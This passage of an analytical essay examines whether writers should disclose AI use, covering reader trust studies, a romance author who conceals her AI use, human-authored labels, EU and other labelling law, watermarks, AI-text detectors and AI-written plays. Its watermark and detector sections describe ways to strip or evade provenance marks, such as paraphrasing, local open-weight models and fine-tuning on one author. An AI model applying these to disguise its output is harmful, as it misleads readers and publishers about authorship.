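That is mildly reassuring, but the study could have missed a real difference. The average penalty was small, and with this sample size the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the penalties for Black and white authors only if that difference was about three times the average penalty. Only 53% of participants correctly recalled the author's race, gender and whether there was an AI disclosure. The study also used a single health article, so it can't show what would happen with a play about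 the author's own community, where readers may care more about who wrote it.

When the same article carried no AI disclosure, two AI models rated it differently depending on the author: GPT-4o-mini favoured Black authors and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct favoured women. Adding the disclosure removed most of the advantage. Both models are small and old, and others may behave differently. A publisher that used a model to screen manuscripts would still need to check whether disclosing AI use lowered some groups' ratings more than others'.

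### Coral Hart's case for keeping quiet

Coral Hart, a South African romance novelist who uses a pseudonym, is unusually open about her reasons for not telling readers that she uses AI. According to The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026), she has published 371 books since February 2025. She chooses the concept, style and characters and outlines the chapters, and a system of AI models drafts and edits the book. A human proofreader then rewrites some of the text and removes "AI tells". By her own estimate she has sold more than a million books, and she had earned over US$1 million in 2026 by October.

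Hart mentions AI only when a sales platform requires it. She told the Guardian that she advises other authors not to disclose their use of it, as Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reported in November. Gizmodo's *For some reason someone who generates AI slop books has unmasked herself* quotes her reason: "there's still a strong stigma around the technology". Many authors seem to agree. The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots that finish a book* cites a BookBub survey of more than 1,200 authors in which about a third used generative AI for plotting, outlining or writing, and most of those didn't tell readers.

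Hart's methods also reduce the risks of not disclosing AI use. Her proofreader makes it less likely that leftover AI text will appear in a published book. 404 Media's *Authors Are Accidentally Leaving AI Prompts In their Novels* describes a romance by Lena McDonald in which readers found a sentence, in the middle of a scene, saying that the passage now had more of another author's style.

Her pen names, of which The Decoder counts 21, may limit the damage if readers find out. If each book had a 0.5% chance of exposing the name on its cover, publishing all 371 under one name would carry an 84% chance of exposure, and on the earlier figures she should tell her readers. Dividing the books evenly among 21 names would lower the chance for each name to about 9%, below the 12.4% threshold above which she would do better to disclose. The 0.5% is invented, and the calculation assumes that exposing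 one name wouldn't lead readers to the others. But it shows why someone who publishes hundreds of books under many names may have less to fear from exposure than a playwright with one name and one play.

Hart's main defence is that her books sell, and she says readers return bad books. Her sales are good evidence that many people enjoy her books, but not that readers are indifferent to AI, because her readers may not know she uses it. Elizabeth Ann West, who co-founded a publisher of AI-generated novels, told the New York Times, "If you hide that there's A.I., it sells just fine." Hart would have little reason to hide her use of AI if she thought readers didn't care.

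In an interview published by The Straits Times, Hart asked whether people who turn against a book only after seeing an AI label dislike the book or just dislike AI. Her example was a novel by Thélyson Orélien, which critics had praised before he was accused of using AI. A critic who then called the same sentences badly written would owe readers an explanation. But someone can admire the sentences and still object to how they were produced, just as someone can like the taste of chocolate and refuse to buy it because of how it was made. Disliking AI may be a preference about how people make books, and Hart's question doesn't show that this preference is irrational.

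Her stronger argument is about safety. Hart has received tens of thousands of hate messages and several death threats, according to The Straits Times. PublishDrive's *Brave New Bookshelf Episode 64* says that people also published private information about her, and argues that such abuse drives the use of AI underground. No reader's preference justifies the abuse, and it is a good reason to protect her identity. But she can use a pen name to keep her real name secret and still tell readers that a book is AI-generated.

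### Making honesty less costly

A rule requiring all writers to tell readers about AI-generated text would remove the advantage of silence if the authorities enforced it. Suppose it added a fine equal to half the playwright's income from the play. Exposure would then cost her all of that income, and she would expect to earn less by staying silent than by disclosing once the chance of exposure passed 6.2%. If the authorities had no realistic chance of catching people, the rule would mostly penalise those who obeyed it. Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), warn that the loss of trust can penalise those who disclose and encourage concealment.

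*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which creators can avoid AI, use it secretly or disclose it to a platform's audience. In the model, the platform makes the most profit with a moderate penalty for concealment, because penalties also reduce the value of AI work that people would have enjoyed. But a government that cared more than the platform about readers' right to choose might accept a heavier penalty.

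A universal disclosure rule wouldn't remove the disclosure penalty. *The transparency dilemma*, which reports the 13 trust experiments, found that people lost trust whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Such a rule could also change the work itself. *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, which reports two experiments in which people used an image generator under different disclosure conditions, argues that creators who expect to disclose AI use change how they work with the AI because they fear audiences will overlook their own contribution. A playwright might write more of the dialogue herself, or make pointless edits so that she could claim a larger share.

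Telling audiences afterwards protects their first impression of the play, which addresses the concern about misjudgement, but it doesn't protect the playwright's reputation for long. Nakano and colleagues' participants lowered their opinion of the author after learning about the AI, even though they had already read and rated the texts. Delay also means people can't consider the use of AI when deciding whether to buy a ticket, unless the booking page gives some warning.

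A fuller account of the human part is fairer than a bare label, but it won't help every writer. In Nakano and colleagues' experiment, 183 comments described the AI's role as appropriate or as mere assistance, and two-thirds of them concerned texts with an AI share below 50%. A novelist who used a model for a tenth of a book would benefit from disclosing that share, because readers may otherwise assume the model wrote all of it. The playwright has to disclose that a model wrote nine-tenths of her play, and her outline and 60 choices belong in the note because they are part of how it was made, even if they don't win back much goodwill.

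The last possibility is to wait until people mind less. Michigan Ross reports that Raj and colleagues consider it an open question whether the penalty will persist, shrink or reverse as AI writing spreads. Schilke and Reimann's later work gives some reason to expect a partial change. They attribute the loss of trust to AI users seeming less typical, less committed to their work and less authentic. AI users should seem more typical as AI use becomes common, but readers may still think that someone who generated a speech made little effort or didn't mean it.

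Secrecy could slow even that change. If writers hide their use of AI in the books that readers enjoy, people will mostly hear about it when a careless mistake reveals it or an author gets caught. Each writer might prefer to wait for others to improve AI's reputation before admitting to using it. West's company, Future Fiction Press, instead puts a disclaimer on its books' Amazon pages, so people who like one of its novels can know that it was AI-generated.

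## What labels say, what the law requires and how claims are checked

Readers can't tell from a disclaimer like Future Fiction Press's whether somebody typed one prompt or spent months outlining and choosing what to keep. They also have to take the publisher's word that the disclaimer is true.

### Five kinds of label

The table shows what five kinds of label would tell an audience about the play with 900 AI-generated lines.

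| Label | What it would say about the play | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Contains AI-generated content" | How much the model wrote and what the playwright did |
| List of tasks | AI used for "writing or story content" | Whether the model wrote one line or 900 |
| Percentage | "90% AI-generated" | Her outline and her 60 choices |
| Credit line | "Conceived and edited by" the playwright, "text generated using" the model | The 100 lines she wrote herself |
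| Mark for human work | Nothing, because the play doesn't qualify | Why the mark is missing |

A yes-or-no label is quick to read, but a play with one generated joke would get the same label as this one. If spell-checking counted as AI use, nearly every new play would carry the label, and audiences would learn almost nothing from it.

A list of tasks at least separates a generated cover from generated dialogue. MyBibliotheca, a website where authors list books for readers, introduced one in November 2026. Its *Disclosing AI on ARC and The Commons* (2026) explains that authors who used AI tick a box and choose from seven categories, including cover art, translation and brainstorming. Readers see an "AI disclosed" tag on the cover and can open the list. But the playwright and a novelist whose model had written a single paragraph would both tick "writing or story content".

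The site runs no detection software and tells readers that nobody has verified the author's answers. Anyone who suspects a false answer can report it, and the site may then question the author, remove the book or ban the author permanently.

The percentage of a work generated by AI is less exact than it looks because it depends on what is counted. Suppose the playwright replaced a third of the words in every generated line. Counting lines that contain any AI-generated words would still give 90%, but counting words would give about 60%. She would have a reason to prefer the second method, because readers in Nakano and colleagues' study thought less of an author as the stated AI share rose. A low percentage can also mislead if, for example, the generated tenth of a novel includes its ending.

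The full programme note discloses more than any of these labels, but only the playwright's records could show that she chose every passage.

### Marks for human work

Some labels identify human-written books rather than AI-generated ones. The best-known example is the Authors Guild's "Human Authored" logo, first released in January 2025. To use it, authors verify their identity, register the title and sign a licence promising that AI generated no more than a trifling amount of the text. Registration is free for Guild members and costs others $10 a title. The Guild's *Human Authored Usage Guidelines* allow the logo on the cover or beside the book's description on a retail site, so buyers can see it before they pay. Buyers can also look up the title in a public database.

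The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* sets out which uses of AI the scheme allows:

| Use of AI | Does the Guild accept it? |
|---|---|
| Correcting spelling and grammar word by word | Yes |
| Making an index or suggesting a title | Yes |
| Brainstorming and outlining | Only "at a very high level", with no AI text in the book |
| Developing characters and plot | No, this goes against the spirit of the scheme |
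| Rewriting whole sentences | No, beyond a trifling amount |
| Making the cover art | No, although the mark certifies only the text |

This is stricter than Amazon's rule, which doesn't depend on who came up with the plot. If the playwright had written all 1,000 lines from a model's plot, the Guild would discourage her from using its mark on the published script. It is less clear whether the Guild could stop her, because the scheme's definition covers only the text, and she would have written all of it.

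The Guild doesn't vet books before issuing the mark, because it knows of no "truly reliable way" to test them. It relies on identity checks, registration numbers, a limit on new titles per year and reports from readers. The limit would probably exclude most books by an author who publishes as fast as Coral Hart. An author who lies breaks the licence and infringes the Guild's trademark, and may have to pay damages or face a claim of consumer fraud.

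Andi Bartz, in *So...how can you prove your work's not AI-generated?*, complains that many such schemes depend on the honour system, so the badge "lacks teeth". The Guild replies that publishing already relies on such promises, since authors guarantee in their contracts that a book is original and no publisher checks this independently before signing. The comparison is only partly fair, because a publisher with a large advance at stake has a strong reason to investigate a broken promise, while a reader who bought one paperback has little to gain from doing so. The mark probably deters careful professionals better than it deters people who never expected to keep their promises.

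Britain has two schemes of its own. Travel Between the Pages' *Human Authored* (2026) reported that the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, launched a Human Authored logo at the London Book Fair on 10 March 2026. A start-up called Books by People had already begun an "Organic Literature Certification" with a group of independent publishers. The Society created its scheme with the Guild, and it also relies on a signed declaration and a searchable database. But Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* lists brainstorming and research among the uses the Society's scheme permits, without the Guild's warning about keeping them to a high level.

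The "Human Authored" label is now available in Canada too. Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026) reports that the union lets its nearly 3,000 members certify their books if they used AI only for assistive tasks such as research and outlining. A novelist who took a detailed chapter outline from a model might therefore qualify under the union's rules but not under the Guild's guidance in the United States, even though readers in both countries would see the same wording.

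Publishers elsewhere are less sure about marks. Belgian publishers are considering one, but Austrian publishers rejected a blanket AI-free sticker as unworkable and adopted a model contract that requires disclosure. With a sticker, publishers would be making a public promise about how somebody else wrote the book. Under the contract, the publisher gets the information but may never pass it on to readers.

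The Authors Guild offers similar contract terms alongside its mark. Kill Zone Blog (2026) quotes a clause under which authors must tell the publisher about any AI-generated text and include no more than "[a de minimis/5%]" of it. The parties choose the limit. The Authors Guild warns that, even without such a clause, an author who hides AI-generated text may break her guarantee that the work is original. The publisher, but not her readers, can then enforce the contract against her.

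### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act creates two duties that affect the arts. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output, including text, so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. People and organisations that use such a system professionally must tell the public when deep fakes and some kinds of text have been generated or altered with AI.

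These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before that date, and the main change here gave some providers more time to meet the rule on marking output. Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Nobody has to label work published before the rules applied.

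The duty to tell the public is much narrower than a general duty to label AI-generated work. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) confirm that only images, audio and video can be deep fakes. The content must resemble existing people, objects, places, other beings or events, and falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" broadly, so it includes a realistic person who could plausibly exist, but not a flying human or an elephant driving a car.

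A separate rule for text requires disclosure only when someone publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest. Addleshaw Goddard notes an exception for text that has had human review or editorial control and for which someone holds editorial responsibility.

Applied to the arts, the rules give roughly these results:

| Work | Must the audience be told under Article 50? |
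|---|---|
| Novel or poem with AI-generated words | No, in the ordinary case |
| Play with AI-generated lines, spoken by actors | No, in the ordinary case |
| Song with AI-generated words and tune, performed by people | Probably not |
| Recording with a realistic AI-generated singer | Probably, if listeners would take the singer for a real person |
| Film or stage projection with a realistic AI-generated person | Yes, if viewers would take the footage as authentic |

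The playwright therefore doesn't have to tell her European audiences about the 900 lines. Even if her play were meant to inform people about a real public inquiry, she could probably rely on the exception for human review, because she read and chose every passage and is responsible for the script.

The deep-fake rule is lighter for works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. Their makers still have to disclose that the work contains deep fakes, but in an appropriate way that doesn't spoil its presentation or enjoyment, according to a Mondaq guide to the draft guidelines. A theatre that projected a realistic generated newsreader could probably put a notice in the programme instead of a caption over the image. Because the work must "evidently" be of one of these kinds, doubtful cases don't qualify. The Commission reads the artistic categories strictly, according to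 Stephenson Harwood.

The European exception for art therefore affects only how the audience is told about a deep fake, which must still be disclosed. Novels and plays mostly fall outside the disclosure rules because the law doesn't treat invented words as deep fakes. Both rules are about mistaking something false for a fact, but a theatregoer who wants to know who wrote a speech already knows that the character is invented.

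The 900 lines may still carry a hidden mark, since the duty to mark output covers text of every kind. That duty applies to the company behind the model, not the playwright. The Commission says such marks concern how content was made, not who made it, so they can't settle who deserves credit. The Commission also encourages platforms to preserve the marks and tell people about them. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes a set of "AI-generated" icons the Commission has proposed.

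Standard editing needs no mark. The Commission's examples include correcting grammar, minor stylistic polishing and AI translation. A machine translation of a play drafted in Polish would need no mark, although Amazon would count it as AI-generated. But paraphrasing does need a mark if it changes a text's style, structure and meaning.

### China, the United States and Britain

China requires more of people who publish online. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require labels that people can see or hear as well as hidden labels in a file's metadata. People who post AI-generated work on a platform must declare it. The platform must check the metadata and add its own notice marking the content as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being AI-generated. If a user asks for a file without a visible label and accepts responsibility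 for labelling it, the provider can supply it but must keep a record for at least six months.

The Chinese rules cover text and have no exception for art like the one in Europe's rules. Someone who serialises an AI-generated novel on a Chinese website would therefore have to declare it. The Measures apply to online services, so they don't directly govern what a theatre prints in its programme.

The United States has no general federal law that requires artists to tell audiences about AI. California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to put hidden marks in generated images, video and audio, and to offer users the option of a visible label. Providers must also offer a free tool that detects their own systems' output. A 2025 amendment set the starting date as 2 August 2026. The Act doesn't cover text. A 2025 New York law requires advertisers to disclose computer-generated performers,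 except in advertisements for films and other expressive works that use the performer in the same way as the work itself.

Britain has no equivalent statute. The government has set up a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, and the performers' union Equity has criticised the taskforce. The closest thing to a duty to disclose is in general consumer law. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 forbids traders to mislead consumers or omit material information they need to decide whether to buy. A theatregoer could argue that the playwright's name on the poster misled her, but she would have to show that the authorship of the lines would matter to an average consumer. The surveys would support her case, although none included a question about tickets.

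### Watermarks and provenance records

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In a design that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words at each step, depending on the previous word. The model then picks green words slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice the difference, but software that has the rule can detect the pattern by counting the green words.

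Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step. A person who doesn't know the rule should use about 100 green words in a 200-word speech, with a typical spread of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.07. If the daughter's speech in the play contains 140, the count is this many spreads above the average:

z = (140 − 100) / 7.07 = 5.7

Fewer than one in ten million human-written speeches would reach that count by chance. If the playwright rewords the speech and the count drops to 120, z is only 2.8, and two or three human-written speeches in a thousand would score at least that high. A publisher could still treat that score as a reason to ask questions, but not as proof.

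Translation or thorough paraphrasing can remove the pattern altogether. Short texts contain too few words for a reliable count, and text whose wording is mostly fixed, such as a list of names, leaves the model few chances to favor green words. A writer can also avoid the watermark by downloading an open-weight model, whose files are available to anyone, and running it on her own computer with watermarking switched off. The absence of a watermark is therefore only weak evidence that a person wrote the text, although a strong watermark is good evidence that AI did.

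Under the Content Credentials standard, a camera or editing program attaches a provenance record to a file, showing where the file came from and what someone did to it. The camera or program also computes a hash, a short code based on the file's contents, and digitally signs the record. If somebody later alters the file, its contents no longer match the hash.

These records suit photographs and recordings better than scripts. A screenshot lacks the original's record, and so does a speech copied into a new document. A signed record also contains only what a device or program registered. The playwright could read a generated speech on her phone and type it into a word processor that logs every keystroke, and the log would accurately show that she typed all of it.

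### How detectors work and how often they are wrong

A detector needs no cooperation from the writer or the model's provider. It is itself a model, trained on many human-written and AI-generated texts to tell them apart by features such as vocabulary and rhythm.

Some of those differences are simple. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) describes a study by Minerva Suvanto and colleagues, who cut twelve detective novels by Agatha Christie and Dorothy L. Sayers into excerpts of about 100 words and had GPT-4.1 rewrite each one. The model replaced "said" with words such as "remarked" or "responded", and its vocabulary was about 22% more varied. When 119 people each compared five pairs of excerpts, they picked out the machine's version 49.9% of the time. Programs that used only single words were right 93% to 98% of the time, but they had been trained on excerpts from the same novels,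 so they might do worse on another writer or another model.

Commercial detectors usually report a percentage, which is easy to misread. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran Pangram, a leading detector, on the 14,419 self-published books in their study. Pangram divides each chapter into short passages and labels each one. The researchers scored each book by the share of passages that Pangram didn't label human-written. A score of 30% meant that the detector flagged 30% of the book's passages, not that there was a 30% chance that AI wrote the book.

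That distinction now matters to ordinary readers. In the summer of 2026, the newsletter platform Substack let them quote Pangram's assessment of any post, without consulting its writers or giving them a meaningful way to opt out. In *The detection wars*, Lynch (2026) describes the score as the likelihood that a post is "human-made" and reports that one of the writers' main questions was what the score measures.

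A detector's error rate can mislead even when it is correct. Suppose a publisher receives 1,000 manuscripts, of which 100 are AI-written. Its detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other 900.

| | AI-written | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 18 | 113 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 882 | 887 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 113 flagged manuscripts, 18 (16%) are human work, although the detector wrongly flags only one human manuscript in 50. If only 10 of the 1,000 manuscripts were AI-written, about two-thirds of the flagged ones would be human work. A publisher can't tell how much to trust a flag without some idea of what share of the manuscripts it receives are AI-written.

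The best detectors now do much better than the one in this example. Chakrabarty and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0.04% and a false-negative rate of 0.14% for the version of Pangram they used. At that false-positive rate, there would be about one false accusation for every three batches like the 1,000 manuscripts above. Across a large market, though, even a small rate adds up. If humans had written all 14,419 of the self-published books, the detector would have wrongly flagged about six.

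In the most recent comparison, *Frontier models need only one text* (December 2026), Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and flagged none of 9,687 human ones. Its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model that the researchers simply asked for a verdict, did equally well on AI texts and flagged one human text. One of the researchers, Bradley Emi, co-founded Pangram, so he has an interest in the result.

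The evidence for fiction is also encouraging. On 200 stories that people or models wrote after the detectors' training ended, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on older fiction. But documents in the main collection averaged only 751 words, so the study provides little evidence about how accurate the detectors would be on a whole novel.

Detectors are worse at recognising text in which a person supplied the ideas and a model supplied or reworked the words. The best general-purpose model identified the AI prose in 81% of such cases. These cases include human drafts with very light AI edits, some of which changed only about 2% of the words, so the errors partly reflect disagreement about what should count as AI prose. Pangram is designed to ignore AI edits below a certain level. The play is one of these mixed cases, because the playwright wrote the outline and the model wrote most of the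 lines. A detector would probably flag much of the script, but it might miss some passages and couldn't show a publisher how much planning she had done.

The same study found that models can also judge where a document's ideas came from. Claude Fable 5.2 did so with 97% accuracy in a sample of 860 documents, including stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. If that holds for whole books, the Guild could one day check whether books follow its rule about plot and characters as well as its rule about text.

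Writers can also try to avoid detection by training a model further on one novelist's books. In Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's 2025 experiment, detectors almost never flagged the output of a model trained this way. Newer versions of the detector Pangram are better at catching disguised text, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with them.

Detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero, another detector, on 1,000 articles that Pangram had already classified. The two disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had classified as AI-generated and GPTZero classified as human. Acting only when both detectors flag a text would therefore protect some human writers but let more AI text through.

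The rate of false positives also depends on how uncertain verdicts are counted. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays written before ChatGPT's release, and therefore by humans. The detectors rarely labelled one "AI". When the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts as positives and accepted low-confidence ones, GPTZero's rate of false positives per essay rose about tenfold. A publisher that investigates every "mixed" manuscript will accuse many more innocent people than one that acts only on a clear "AI" verdict.

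*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that the AI-text detectors Pangram and GPTZero were generally accurate across several types of writing, while Originality.ai was less consistent, especially on creative fiction.

### The Authors Guild's advice on accusations

In May 2026, the Authors Guild tested five AI detectors on ten of its own articles, all published in 2022 or earlier. The scores in the Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* are the detectors' estimates of how much of each article was AI-written. All of them should have been close to zero.

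| Detector | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% |
| Originality.ai | 0% | 1% |
| Grammarly | 0% | 9% |
| ZeroGPT | 5.3% | 76.3% |
| Sidekicker.ai | 71% | 100% |

ZeroGPT gave the Guild's obituary for Joan Didion an AI score of 66%. The Guild's test is good evidence against the two worst detectors but weaker evidence about the others, because a detector that made no errors on ten articles could still wrongly flag up to a quarter of human texts. The Guild also included no AI-written articles, so a program that always returned "0%" would have got a perfect score.

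The Guild argues that skilled writers are at particular risk of being mistaken for AI because models learned from polished prose, so there may be "little difference to find" between their writing and a model's. The studies of current detectors don't support that as a general claim, since the best detectors separate human from AI prose very well, but it remains a reasonable worry about cheap detectors.

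Its advice to publishers is that they should:

- never rely on a detector alone, and never cancel a contract or withdraw a book because of a score or an accusation alone
- tell authors which methods they use
- keep track of how accurate those methods currently are
- give an accused author a full and fair chance to respond

The Authors Guild says that cancelling a book on a detector's score alone would be a material breach of contract. That would depend on the contract, but an accusation can end a writer's career, and a score can't show how AI text got into a manuscript. An editor might have run a chapter through a chatbot without telling the author. The Guild's *AI Best Practices for Publishers*, which followed in the autumn, also asks authors to be transparent about their use of AI.

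A chance to respond does little for an author if no evidence she can offer would count. Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, describes an author whose agent dropped her after a British publisher ran her manuscript through Pangram. She had offered 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans. Friedman points out that writers can use AI throughout revision, so drafts don't show who wrote the sentences in them. A model could also produce 11 drafts of a novel on request.

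Readers found that the AI detector Pangram rated "The Serpent in the Grove", Jamir Nazir's winning regional entry for the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, as 100% AI-generated. *Granta*, which published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for this. The prize's organisers cleared Nazir of misconduct, and the story went on to win the overall prize. Outsiders will reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they trust the detector or the inquiry, and the score alone can't settle who is right.

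The newest models perform well enough that asking one whether a text is AI-written is no longer a foolish first step, but the answer can be wrong even when the reasons given sound persuasive. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy on AI prose with human ideas fell from 80% to 35% when its explanation relied on an early date in the text as proof of human authorship.

A model can sometimes recognise an established writer's style, which might help the writer show that a manuscript is theirs. Opus 5.5 correctly named the author of 92% of stories by writers it rated as very familiar, but less than 2% of stories by writers it rated as completely unfamiliar. This would not help a first-time novelist.

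She could offer to discuss her choices, write a new scene under supervision or share a full editing history instead of a few saved drafts. None of these is conclusive, because someone can retype generated text and a good writer may work badly with an editor watching. Together they would still give a publisher more evidence than finished drafts do, especially if the contract specified from the start which records to keep.

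## Practice in theatre and on screen

The companies that staged the best-known AI-written plays mentioned the technology in their publicity because they hoped it would attract audiences, whereas the playwright with 900 generated lines worries that it will put people off. But even companies that are open about using AI have struggled to say accurately who wrote the words.

### A computer musical and a robot's play

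*Beyond the Fence*, billed as the "first computer musical", opened in London's West End in February 2016. Rosa writes in *Five Years after the First Theatre Play Generated by GPT-2* that one program suggested the concept, another generated a plot, and others produced music and lyrics. People then edited this material heavily or just took ideas from it. The makers estimated that computers had generated about 25% of the final script, so the slogan, taken literally, overstated the computers' contribution.

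The slogan also changed how critics approached the show. *Performing the Post-Anthropocene* (van Heerden, Duman and Bas, 2023) recounts that reviewers tried to pick out the more human and the more computer-generated parts and judge them separately, though the heavy editing must have made that largely guesswork.

The Švanda Theatre in Prague premiered *AI: When a Robot Writes a Play* online on 26 February 2021. GPT-2, an early predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, generated most of the dialogue in English, and software translated it into Czech. People wrote the stage directions and did everything else, from costumes to music. Rosa, one of the project's researchers, says that GPT-2 generated 90% of the script. Van Heerden and colleagues say that it generated 92% of the characters' lines.

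The team published the script with every human change marked, so readers can see which lines the dramaturg typed in to start a scene and which ones the model added. That is more detail than any credit line or percentage can give. But the team generated 15 scenes and staged eight, and the annotated script can't show what the other seven were like.

The published script lists the program, THEaiTRobot 1.0, as its first author, ahead of four people. A program can't take responsibility for a play, so listing it as an author is a poor use of the credit. The listing probably misled few people, because the script also named the humans and the annotations showed what the program and the people had each done.

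The team also designed the program so that it could fairly get most of the credit for the script. The operator typed in a setting, two characters and their opening lines, and the model continued the scene. The first version offered five options for each next line. The theatre people using it felt this gave them so much control that the script was more their work than the machine's. Choosing line by line was also slow, and they found it hard to judge a line in isolation. The researchers cut the choice to one continuation, which the operator could accept or replace, and later had the model generate ten lines at a time.

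This is one of the few cases in which people tried several ways of working with a model and reported how each affected their sense of authorship. It suggests that the amount of text covered by each choice matters, as well as the number of choices. The playwright who picked among four versions of each 15-line passage had more alternatives than the final Prague operators, but couldn't choose individual lines as the first Prague operators could. Someone can feel like an author without being one, and the Prague team wanted the machine to be the author.

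### How Prague received the play

The play stayed in the theatre's repertoire for two years and was performed about once a month. Rosa recalls that audiences were attentive, often laughed and were surprised when the hour was up. Spectators on a Czech theatre website gave it 61%, which put it in the bottom quarter of plays rated there, though some human-written plays scored lower, including some from the same theatre. Professional reviews were mixed but mostly negative. Rosa thinks the play was roughly as good as the work of a below-average or bad human playwright. The researchers considered it a great success that people could judge the result as a full play.

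The performers disliked the script more. They couldn't follow their characters' reasoning across gaps in the dialogue, and they weren't allowed to change the words. Several members of the team, including atheists, complained that the script had no soul. They said that when a human writer's line confused them, they could look for what the writer had meant, and they enjoyed the search even if it failed. They believed this script had no intended meaning to find, so they had to invent one.

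The complaint fits Danto's view, but everyone in the company knew that a model had written the lines. The lines were also often nonsense, so we can't separate the effect of knowing their source from the effect of a bad script. A fairer test would give actors a good generated scene, which is much easier to produce now, and tell only half of them that a model wrote it.

The theatre had promoted the play as AI-generated, so spectators knew this before they saw it. An expert discussion followed every performance, and some people told the team that the discussion was better than the play. Spectators learned far more there about how the script was made than they could have from a programme note.

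### Molière without Molière

*L'Astrologue ou les faux présages* is a new comedy in the style of Molière, about a rich man who lets a fraudulent astrologer choose his daughter's husband. It premiered at the Opéra Royal in Versailles on 5 and 6 May 2026. The Théâtre Molière Sorbonne, a university company that revives seventeenth-century stagecraft, created it with Obvious, a trio of artists whose AI-generated portrait sold at Christie's for $432,000.

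A member of Obvious told La Brèche (*L’IA générative ou l’art du théâtre sur commande*, 2026) that the text took 20,000 exchanges with Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral. According to TechRadar's *I think therefore I am* (2026), the first draft was only eight pages long, and the director, Mickaël Bouffard, called it "not very interesting". Sorbonne University's *Molière Ex Machina* describes long sessions in which the team proposed situations, told the model why a passage didn't work and asked for another version. The title also came from the model.

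Sorbonne Université's press kit, *L'Astrologue ou les Faux Présages* (2026), credits the text to five people: the three members of Obvious, Bouffard, and Coraline Renaux, a doctoral student who also plays the daughter. But it also states that no human wrote a word of the play. Both statements can be true only if "text by" means something other than writing the words. The five planned the play and rejected, corrected and chose material for it, and they can answer for the result. Under Cao's test of meaningful control, they have a strong claim to be the play's authors, much stronger than that of someone who typed a single prompt. Even so, audiences would normally take "text by" to mean that the people named wrote the dialogue.

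The full credits call the play an original creation "assisted by" AI, and a separate line names Le Chat as the basis for the text model. If the model produced every word, "assisted" is too weak, and under Amazon's definition the dialogue would be AI-generated however carefully the team had supervised it. The university calls the play co-written with AI, while Obvious' *SELF ORIGINATED PROJECT N.2*, on the artists' own website, describes the dialogue, costumes, set and music as all generated with AI algorithms. These three accounts could give audience members different ideas of what the model did.

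The credits work well in describing the play as an imitation of Molière and naming the two artists and the composer whose styles the designs and music copied. This is close to the acknowledgement proposed earlier for a model trained on one novelist's books, and it is easier here because nobody could think that Molière, who died in 1673, had endorsed the play.

The first audience consisted of people connected with the project, its patrons, and university staff and students. The public could buy tickets for a Paris run from 25 to 28 June. A sponsored notice, Sortiraparis' *The Astrologer or False Omens at the Théâtre de la Cité Internationale* (2026), mentioned AI in its opening description but listed the five people under "Text written by". Someone who read it before booking would have learned that AI was involved, but not that it had supplied all the words.

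The French press was mostly impressed. *Télérama* praised the show for bringing Molière back to life, though it found the play sometimes seemed like a pastiche. TechRadar reported the views of two theatregoers, one of whom thought the plot felt real. The other said a decent writer could have done the same without AI, which is an objection to the use of AI rather than to the play's quality.

### A reading in Livermore and a contest in Knoxville

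SPARC Theater, a company in Livermore, California, presented *Entangled* as a script-in-hand reading from 13 to 15 March 2026. Descriptions of who wrote the play varied. An early press release, SPARC Theater's *AI and Intimacy Take Center Stage* (2025), announced a script "generated entirely by artificial intelligence". Shortly before the reading, Livermore Vine (2026) attributed the material to Claude, working from prompts by Michael Wayne Rice, who directs the company's science programme. Livermore Lab Foundation's *LLF Sponsors 2026 Science@Play Theme* described the play as a collaboration between Rice and Claude.

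Each description fits part of what happened. Lisa Tromovitch, the company's artistic director, explained in Pleasanton Weekly that Rice wrote a 50-page prompt on characters, objectives, obstacles and arcs to get a 58-page script. "Generated entirely" may be accurate for the dialogue, but it leaves out a great deal of human work.

The long prompt didn't give Rice full control, either. He kept asking for conflict between the characters, but the model kept avoiding it, so the play never reached a real climax. Audiences wondered whether companies had made their chatbots too agreeable to write drama. That is possible. GPT-2, which nobody had trained to be agreeable, put plenty of sex and violence in the Prague play, but the two plays were made too differently for the comparison to be conclusive. Rice had also chosen not to feed the model scripts by living playwrights, which may have weakened the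 result. One spectator concluded that living playwrights needn't worry about their jobs "just yet", and many others apparently found the evening reassuring.

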